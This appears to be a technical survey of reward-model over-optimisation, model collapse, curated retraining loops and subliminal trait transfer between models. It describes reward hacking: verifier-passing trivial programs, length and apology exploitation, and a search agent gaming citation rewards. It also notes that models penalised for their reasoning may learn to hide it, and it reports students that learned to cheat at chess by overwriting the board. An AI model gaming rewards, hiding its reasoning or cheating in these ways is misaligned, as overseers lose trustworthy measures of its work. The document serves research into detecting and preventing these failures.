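In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how selective developers can be with a given number of labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score.

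Their theory says that the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons include at most 2M different answers. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent, so the labels reveal nothing about answers outside that set, and the most a perfect judge could do is find the best answer in it.

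The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Ten times as many labels raise the limit by log 10, or 2.3, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates. The gain grows slowly, with the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

The experiments fit this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. The pattern also held when simulated noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human labels or by training a model against the proxies.

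Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. It can happen with rubrics too. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

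### Thin and heavy tails

A score can be treated as true quality plus an error, and the result of hard selection depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 8 points above average then has an expected quality 4 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

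Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An error above 8 then occurs about once in 500 answers, while a quality of 8 standard deviations above average occurs less than once in a quadrillion. Almost every answer that scores above 8 does so because of an error, and its quality is probably about average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. For example, with the same 1/t³ tail, one in a billion of the starting model's answers has an error above 1,000. If training raises that share to 1%, the average reward rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is only 0.15. If 1% of the trained model's answers instead have errors above 100,000, the average reward rises by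 at least 1,000, and the KL divergence is only 0.29.

If the errors were normally distributed, moving 1% of the probability to equally rare answers would add only 0.06 and 0.08 to the reward. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer originally was, and with heavy-tailed errors the reward grows much faster than that.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with thin tails. They warn that future sources of reward may be different. Thin tails also aren't enough for safety. If errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, a higher proxy score should never mean a lower gold score, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on answers where longer was better may keep rewarding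 length after it has stopped helping.

### Signs in the answers

Growth in answer length is one of the first things to check. Gao and colleagues saw models trained with human feedback write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and its answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four.

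Stock phrases are another sign of these errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model in training apologised more and more until training collapsed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers.

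To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the words also became more common in responses without it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had developed the same tendency.

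Developers can use the same comparison for any feature they suspect. They take pairs of answers that differ in the feature but respond to the same prompt, check which answer the reward model scores higher, and have people judge whether the higher score makes sense. Flattery, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, needs a separate test because users may like it.

The clearest warning sign is a reward that stays steady or rises while an independent measure falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching often, using the right format and giving citations that looked well grounded. The reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Allowing longer answers didn't fix this, and the developers concluded that the problem was how the reward added up its parts.

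Open-ended writing often has no reference answer, so people have to compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such held-out human judgements along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. If the reward rises while human ratings stay flat, that suggests over-optimisation. But rising ratings don't rule it out, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more answers after RLHF even though accuracy had barely changed. Where possible, evaluators need reference answers or enough time to check facts.

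### Valid proofs of weak specifications

Formal verification is one of the strictest filters. A verifier is a program that checks a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification for every possible input. Tan (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026) used a verifier's results as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote code in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs. The reward included partial credit for code that compiled, and its average on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

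Tan then read some of the programs. One task was about packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another task was to calculate the area left on a farm. Its specification contained a function that did this, and the model's program called the function and returned the result. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier correctly passed them.

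In terms of pass rates, ψ was zero for programs that broke the specification but could be high for programs that failed the intended task. Tan examined only five tasks whose outputs the training run had logged, so the thesis doesn't show how much of the improvement came from such programs.

To remove bad tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. About half (1,149) passed. On these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The scores were low partly because this set of tasks was harder and broader. A larger model, which had up to four attempts per task and could use the verifier's error messages, went from solving 5.4% of held-out tasks to 31.1%.

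Developers can catch the weakest specifications with less effort by submitting programs that do nothing useful, such as one that always returns 0. If the verifier accepts such a program, someone should look at the task before it enters training.

### Limiting KL divergence and stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At a given KL divergence from the initial model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

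A model can become less accurate even when its KL divergence stays small. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A model can change a few decisive words, such as a verdict, without changing much of its text.

Developers can't tell from the training reward when the model has peaked and training should stop. In Tan's first run, the training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752 over the last 70 steps while the held-out reward fell from 0.581 to 0.539. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward fell by more than half in 30 steps. Developers therefore need to test saved versions of the model often, using a measure that isn't part of the reward, and go back to the best one.

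### Groups of reward models and length correction

Developers can train several reward models and use the average or the lowest of their scores. If three reward models score an answer 9, 8.5 and 3, taking the lowest gives it a 3, so it ranks low even if the first two models share an error. If each model independently has a 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, the chance that all three overrate it is 0.1%.

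Reward models trained on the same labels tend to share errors. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. For example, if every model in a group is biased towards long answers, adding another with the same bias would not correct it.

A length penalty can offset a filter's bias toward long answers. Suppose a 400-word answer scores 6.0 and a 200-word answer scores 5.6. A penalty of 0.3 points per 100 words changes the scores to 4.8 and 5.0, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The right penalty is hard to choose because some questions need long answers.

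Correcting for length also leaves the reward's other errors in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A plausible explanation is that when longer answers no longer raise the score, training favours other features that do. The paper also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

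### Fresh labels on current outputs

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar text is to label it. Developers pause training, have people compare the model's latest answers, and retrain the reward model on the new comparisons. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages with a new reward model at each, the gold score becomes

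$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

In the earlier example for reinforcement learning, two stages would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to 3.03. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption in repeated training. In the formula, fresh labels also don't reduce the losses included in α, such as those from random noise in the scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

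Another version avoids collecting new labels by reusing old ones. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training, picked the 2,000 existing preference pairs most similar to the model's current answers, and retrained the reward model on them. They tried four rules for choosing the pairs, based on how closely the preferred answer, the rejected answer or both resembled the model's own. After two rounds, the four resulting models won 53% to 59% of comparisons with a model whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random pairs. Against a model whose reward model had learned from 75,000 pairs, two of the four won 55% of comparisons and the other two won 41%.

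These results are only suggestive, because Krishna and Sahoo used GPT-2 Medium, a very small and old model, and had another model judge the answers. Old pairs also can't help with an error that first appears during training, such as a new stock phrase, because nobody has labelled an example of it.

### A second filter outside training

Every measure so far works better if developers also keep a score that is never used in training. They can reserve a judge model, a set of human ratings or some hidden tests, and use it only to check saved versions of the model. If scores from the training filter rise while the reserved scores fall, that is the same pattern Gao and colleagues saw with their gold model.

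The reserved filter should differ from the training filter in its labels and, if possible, its base model, because a copy trained with a different random seed will probably accept the same mistakes. The reserved filter also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions. If they test 50 versions and keep the one it scores highest, they are doing best-of-50 selection against that filter, and the winner's score will tend to be too high. A final check needs fresh prompts and, ideally, people who had no part in choosing the version.

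Some developers also use automated monitors to check a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer, for signs that it is exploiting the reward. Penalising a model for its visible reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

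OpenAI accidentally let graders access the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an outside safety group. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now tests, during training and again before release, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

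## Repeating the cycle over many rounds

After training, developers can use the new model to generate candidates for another round. Its candidates are usually better than the old model's, so the same filter lets through fewer errors. But the new model also produces fewer outputs of the kinds that the filter rejected or the sample missed by chance, so the next model learns from less varied data.

### Retraining without a filter

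*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how model collapse develops when models are trained on model output that no one has checked. Models first lose rare content. After many generations, their output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less.

Sampling is the main reason topics disappear over repeated rounds. If a topic makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 texts misses it 37% of the time. A model that reproduces its training data perfectly will then never write about that topic again. Any topic can be lost this way in any round, so eventually only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each topic's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. Real models also introduce errors because they can't represent every pattern in the data and training doesn't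 find the best possible fit.

To test this on language, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, and the next generation trained on that output. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better). Later generations, which saw no original text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

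Another run mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. It also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison isn't exact.

### What real data prevents

Developers can keep data from earlier rounds as they add new data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and others as evidence that accumulating data across rounds can keep errors bounded.

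Suppose a model learns only the average height of a population, starting from 1,000 real people, and simulates 1,000 more in each round. If each new batch replaces the old one, every round adds as much error variance as the real sample did, so after 40 rounds the variance is 41 times its original value. If the data accumulates, the first simulated batch is half of the total and adds only a quarter as much variance as the real sample did. The next is a third of the total and adds a ninth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the variance stays below 1.65 times its original value, even though the share of real people shrinks towards zero. Accumulating data limits the error in this example but doesn't improve the estimate.

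*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) reports that even one real example per round can prevent collapse in some simple models. The result concerns exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. A later version of the paper appeared in Physical Review Letters in May 2026, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*.

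A model of a coin estimates the chance of heads from 100 tosses, simulates 100 new tosses with that chance, and estimates the chance again from the simulated tosses. The estimate drifts randomly until a round comes up all heads or all tails, after which it can never change. Adding one toss of a real coin to each round keeps the estimate from getting stuck permanently, because the real coin will eventually land on the missing side.

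However, a model can avoid collapse and still be badly wrong. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for the model's long-run estimates when simulated data far outnumbers real data. For a fair coin with one real toss per round, the formula gives every estimate from 0% to 100% heads the same probability. With ten real tosses per round, the estimates centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If the coin came up heads only 1% of the time, one real toss per round would leave the model's estimate below 0.1% about 89% of the time, so rare content needs far more than one real example per round.

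The researchers caution that large neural networks have many more parameters than classical statistics assumes. A language-model developer shouldn't count on a single real example. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to test larger models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share of synthetic data in a mix with real data has an upper limit that depends on the task.

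### Repeated selection by preference

With filtering, the data no longer drifts at random. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four images for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects these enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if each new model trains only on images chosen this way.

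They assume that a user sees K candidates and picks one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two candidates to K. When K is very large, one round of selection and retraining multiplies the probability of each output x by e^(r(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. After t rounds,

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)}$$

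where p₀ is the starting model. This is the KL-regularised solution for RLHF with β = 1/t. Five rounds of choosing and retraining thus have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.2, although nobody has fitted a reward model or run reinforcement learning. The equivalence assumes that each new model reproduces its training distribution exactly.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of output equally often, and the reward r is log 2 (about 0.69) for the preferred kind and 0 for the other. Each round then doubles the odds of the preferred kind. Ferbach and colleagues track the average and variance of e^r, which here is 2 for the preferred kind and 1 for the other.

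| Round | Preferred kind | Average of e^r | Variance of e^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 89% | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 94% | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.97 | 0.03 |

They prove that this pattern is general. The average rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance, until the average reaches the highest reward the starting model could earn and the variance falls to zero. Progress slows along the way because users have less variety to choose from.

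Having fewer candidates slows this down but doesn't change the end result. If users choose between only two outputs at a time, the preferred kind reaches 86% after five rounds instead of 97%.

Small preferences also build up. If a filter scores answers with bullet points 0.1 higher than equally good answers without them, it picks them only 52.5% of the time in a direct comparison. After 50 rounds, the odds in favour of bullet points are 148 times their starting value. An audit of a single round could easily miss a bias this small.

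A limit on KL divergence won't catch the drift either if developers measure it from the previous round's model. In the two-kinds example, no round moves the model by more than 0.06, but after five rounds it is 0.56 from where it started. Developers should measure the distance from the original model.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained the generator. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

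In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so the generator gradually made more images of some classes and fewer of others.

### Adding real data to a curated loop

Mixing real data into each round changes where a curated loop ends up. If half of each round's training data is curated and the other half is real data in which the two kinds of output are still equally common, the preferred kind settles at 64% instead of approaching 100%. With 10% real data, it settles at 91%. The real data keeps reintroducing the less popular kind, much as a KL penalty holds a model near its starting point. Samples saved from the original model can have the same effect.

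Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward still ends up higher than in the original data. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move, but only if synthetic data is a small enough share of the mixture, which means less than a quarter when there are four candidates per choice. The proof doesn't cover larger shares, though they aren't necessarily unsafe.

In a repeat of the confidence experiment with two-thirds real images, the ten classes stayed about equally common. The average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

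### Repeated filtering and the truth

A high reward doesn't guarantee an accurate model. Yi and colleagues studied how close a model gets to the truth when it is retrained on synthetic examples that a filter accepts only if they fit the filter's assumptions.

The analysis covers linear regression, in which a model learns how much each input contributes to a result. A small real dataset gives a rough first estimate. The model then generates new examples, and the filter rejects those too far from the filter's own predictions. This reduces the variance of the estimate, because the filter removes examples that reflect accidents in the small real sample. But it also adds bias if the filter is wrong. One round helps when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

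Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges on the filter's estimate, provided that the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's starting estimate is 12 and the filter's estimate is 9. If each round removes 30% of the remaining distance between the two estimates, the model's estimates over the first five rounds are 11.1, 10.5, 10.0, 9.7 and 9.5, and later ones approach 9. The error almost disappears after three rounds and then grows toward 1. A developer who tests only the first three rounds would conclude that the loop works and should continue.

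A stricter filter changes how fast the model reaches its final state, but not the state itself. Even a perfect filter needs several rounds, because one round removes only part of the error in the starting estimate, even with unlimited synthetic data. The final result changes gradually with the filter's bias, whereas Feng and colleagues proved that in two-label classification it switches suddenly at a breakdown point.

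Yi and colleagues then tried repeated filtering on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and had another network score how real each generated digit looked. In each round they kept the top 10% of images for each digit and retrained the generator on them. Ranking each digit separately stopped the easiest digits from filling the dataset.

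Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means they are more alike. After 40 rounds, the best filtered generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images became much worse.

However, the filter had learned from all 60,000 real images. The generator trained directly on only 500 of them, but the filter's choices gave it information about the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can turn 500 images into the equivalent of 60,000 by itself. Filters trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

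Even with the strongest filter, improvement eventually levelled off. The researchers say this happened because the first 500 images had limited variety and the filter rejected too many digits in styles that were hard for the generator to draw.

They also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news. They used 12.5% of the XSUM training set, as Feng and colleagues had for their generator, but repeated the cycle for 15 rounds. In each round the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting level.

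This filter had the reference answers, as did Feng and colleagues' oracle. The test therefore shows that repeated selection can pass on information from a good filter, but it doesn't show how well a judge without the answers would do.

### Two definitions of a good model

In both theories, the filter determines where the model ends up. Their conclusions can seem to disagree because the researchers define a good model differently. Ferbach and colleagues judge the model by the reward that users give, and they prove that repeated curation raises this reward to its maximum. Yi and colleagues judge the model by its distance from the truth, so they count a model that matches a mistaken filter as a failure, and they warn that early gains can reverse.

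The right definition depends on the data. If people are choosing wallpaper patterns, their preferences are the goal, and the main drawback of more rounds is less variety. If they are choosing medical explanations, preference is only a rough guide to accuracy, and more rounds will make the model better at satisfying the judges whether or not the judges are right. In a study by Wen and colleagues, for example, evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

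The theories also differ on variety. In Yi's theory, there is one correct set of parameters for the model to reach. In Ferbach's, the model can keep many different outputs if they all earn the highest reward, but each round uses a limited sample, so some can still disappear by chance, as they do in model collapse.

### Hostile curators

Whoever chooses the data also influences how the model changes over repeated rounds of training. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that hires people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. If the rival retrains its model on users' choices, the model may drift away from what real customers want.

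Suppose honest users favour one kind of output by two to one, as in the earlier example, while hostile users favour the other kind by the same amount. If hostile users are less than a third of the total, the honest users' favourite eventually makes up all of the output. If hostile users are 40%, its share settles at 80%, and if they are half, at 50%. Wei and Zhang prove more generally that the average reward for honest users keeps rising as long as hostile users' preferences aren't negatively correlated with theirs.

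One experiment tested several attacks on a CIFAR-10 generator. Simulated users preferred the ten classes in a fixed order, with rewards from 10 for aeroplanes down to 1 for trucks. The attacker could reverse 20% of the preference labels. Without an attack, the generator made more and more aeroplanes. When the attacker reversed labels at random, the generator still made a fair number of aeroplanes and cars, though results varied widely between runs. When the attacker targeted the labels whose reversal would do the most damage, the generator shifted to the classes that users liked least. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the five targeted attacks.

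The images still looked about as good as before, so an ordinary check of image quality would have missed the attack. Adding real images moved the class proportions back towards those in the real data, but did not restore users' preferences. All ten classes are equally common in CIFAR-10, so perfectly matching the real data would give an average reward of only 5.5.

Removing unusual choices is risky because some honest users have unusual tastes. Hostile users can also avoid detection, as the attacks were designed to keep altered preferences close to genuine ones. A safer check would be to have a separate group of trusted people judge some of the same items, then look for systematic differences between their judgments and the users'. This could reveal an attack before the next round of training, though it wouldn't stop one.

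### Models that train on each other

A developer's loop may also take in output from other models, for instance through text and images collected from the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when this happens, better curation of a model's data can make that model worse.

Suppose a caption model and an image model learn from each other. Curators choose captions in a more accurate but less detailed style, which raises the caption model's accuracy by 1 point and lowers its detail by 1 point. The image model learns from these captions. It loses half as much detail as the caption model did, and its accuracy falls by 0.75 points for each missing point of detail. The caption model then learns from the image model's output, and curators select captions in the same way again.

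| Round | Caption accuracy | Caption detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −1.50 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −0.31 | −1.88 |
| Long run | −0.50 | −2.00 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the mechanism Zhang and colleagues describe. Each round of curation raises accuracy, but the loss of detail comes back through the other model and outweighs the gain. A developer who tested only the first round would see an improvement.

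The researchers looked for the effect in two image generators with conflicting rewards, one for warm colours and the other for cool ones. At first, each generator's training images were half real and half curated. They then added 2,000 curated images to the 8,000 that the warm generator used in each round. This helped when no more than 30% of the warm generator's synthetic images came from the cool generator. In a setting with a larger share from the cool generator, the same addition lowered the warm generator's reward.

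The extra images also cut the share of real data in the warm generator's training set from 50% to 40%, which may have contributed. When all of the cool generator's synthetic images came from the warm one, more curation of the warm generator tended to hurt the cool one.

The evidence for language models is weaker. In a test with two copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, one copy summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. Each copy's performance on its own task barely changed. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the training and test texts. The theory also shows that the two models settle into a stable state if each uses enough real data, but users may still dislike that state.

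### Running the loop in practice

All of this work suggests that developers should put at least as much effort into updating the filter as into generating more data. If a filter's estimate of the answer is 9 when the correct answer is 10, more rounds bring the model closer to 9. Yi and colleagues didn't test a filter that changes between rounds, but their theory implies that changing the filter's estimate to 9.8 would make the model approach 9.8 instead. Correcting the filter requires new information, such as expert labels or better tests, rather than more labels from the same judge model.

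Developers should also remeasure φ and ψ each round, because training can raise ψ, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. If ψ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the share of wrong candidates falls from 30% to 20%, the error rate of the filtered data rises from 9% to 12%, even though the generator has improved.

Developers should keep real data in the mixture in every round and record its source so that nobody later mistakes model output for human work. Shumailov and colleagues warn that recording the source is hard for text from the web. Since a random sample can miss small topics, developers can set a minimum number of real examples for each important topic, language or method. But they should not expect real data to correct a biased filter, as the attack on CIFAR-10 shows.

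Average scores don't reveal lost variety, so developers need to measure variety separately. For maths, they could count the different methods among the correct solutions to each problem. For open-ended writing, they could measure the average similarity of answers to the same prompt. They should compare the results with those for the original data and model, because small losses in each round can add up. If each round loses 5% of the remaining methods, about 40% are gone after ten rounds.

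Finally, developers need a rule for stopping, and they should choose it before the first round. Suppose they decide to continue only while accuracy on independently checked questions rises by at least 1 point per round and the model keeps at least 70% of its original methods. The results might look like this:

| Round | Average filter score | Checked accuracy | Methods kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 62% | 100% |
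| 1 | 5.7 | 66% | 93% |
| 2 | 6.2 | 69% | 84% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 67% | 61% |

The rule stops the loop after round 3 and keeps the round 2 model, which is as accurate as the round 3 model and more varied. Developers looking only at the filter's score would have had no reason to stop. The test must be large enough to detect the gain the rule requires. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 69% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 1-point rule would be more reliable with several thousand questions or a question-by-question comparison of the two models. If developers then improve the filter, they can restart from the round 2 model, but they should still measure variety against round 0.

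## Checking for traits that pass through a correct filter

A filter checks candidates one at a time, but a model in training also learns patterns across the whole dataset. If a trait of the generator slightly shifts many of its choices, the dataset will contain that shift even if every candidate is acceptable.

Suppose a model asked for random numbers writes even ones 50% of the time, and an instruction to love owls raises this to 52%. Nobody could detect the instruction from a sequence of ten numbers. But 10,000 such sequences contain about 52,000 even numbers instead of 50,000, a gap of more than 12 standard errors. A filter that removes everything except numbers will leave this gap in place even if it works perfectly, with φ = 1 and ψ = 0.

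### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that traces like these can change a model's behaviour, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before every input, tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers.
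3. The researchers discard every completion that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the cat prompt, on what is left.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals (cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes). The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

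Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained student copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both text and images, on 100,000 number sequences from each teacher. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat in 39%, so they seem to have picked up the topic of cats more than their teachers' attitude toward them.

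Training on numbers alone did not produce the change. Amjith and colleagues measured how far each student's internal representation of unrelated images had moved towards its teacher's favourite animal or colour. A shift of 100% would equal the distance between images of that thing and images of other things. The average shift was 5.44% for students of teachers with a favourite and −0.08% for students of a teacher without one.

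*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the two models must be related. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The cat prompt acts much like such a vector. It makes the teacher talk about cats and also changes the numbers it generates in ways unrelated to cats. A student can learn to imitate those generated numbers by learning a similar vector, which makes it favour cats too.

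When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. But a vector's side effects on numbers depend on the model. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same traits, so training on those numbers would not push an OLMo student toward the vectors. The researchers don't claim that a single vector explains the whole effect, since undoing the learned vector in a student removed only a little over half of the trait in some tests.

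Traits less harmless than animal preferences can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher to cheat and trained three students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of an unsteered teacher or of teachers steered at random. Each student played only 64 games, so each student's rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

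These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. But Dubiński and colleagues also found that a trait can pass through ordinary text. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%.

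Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible. They did not test how much transfer occurs in the larger and more varied datasets that developers use. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of generated examples.

### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Instead of changing a large weight matrix W₀ directly, developers freeze it and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

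$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r sets how thin the matrices are, and α sets the size of the change. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A low rank limits the kinds of change the model can learn, and a change that affects both numbers and animals may be the easiest to learn.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 sequences per teacher. For most of the animal preferences that transferred, the effect rose with rank and then fell. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

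It also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the highest share of answers that mentioned wolves at any rank from 2 to 256. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts tell the model that it is Qwen or ChatGPT.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

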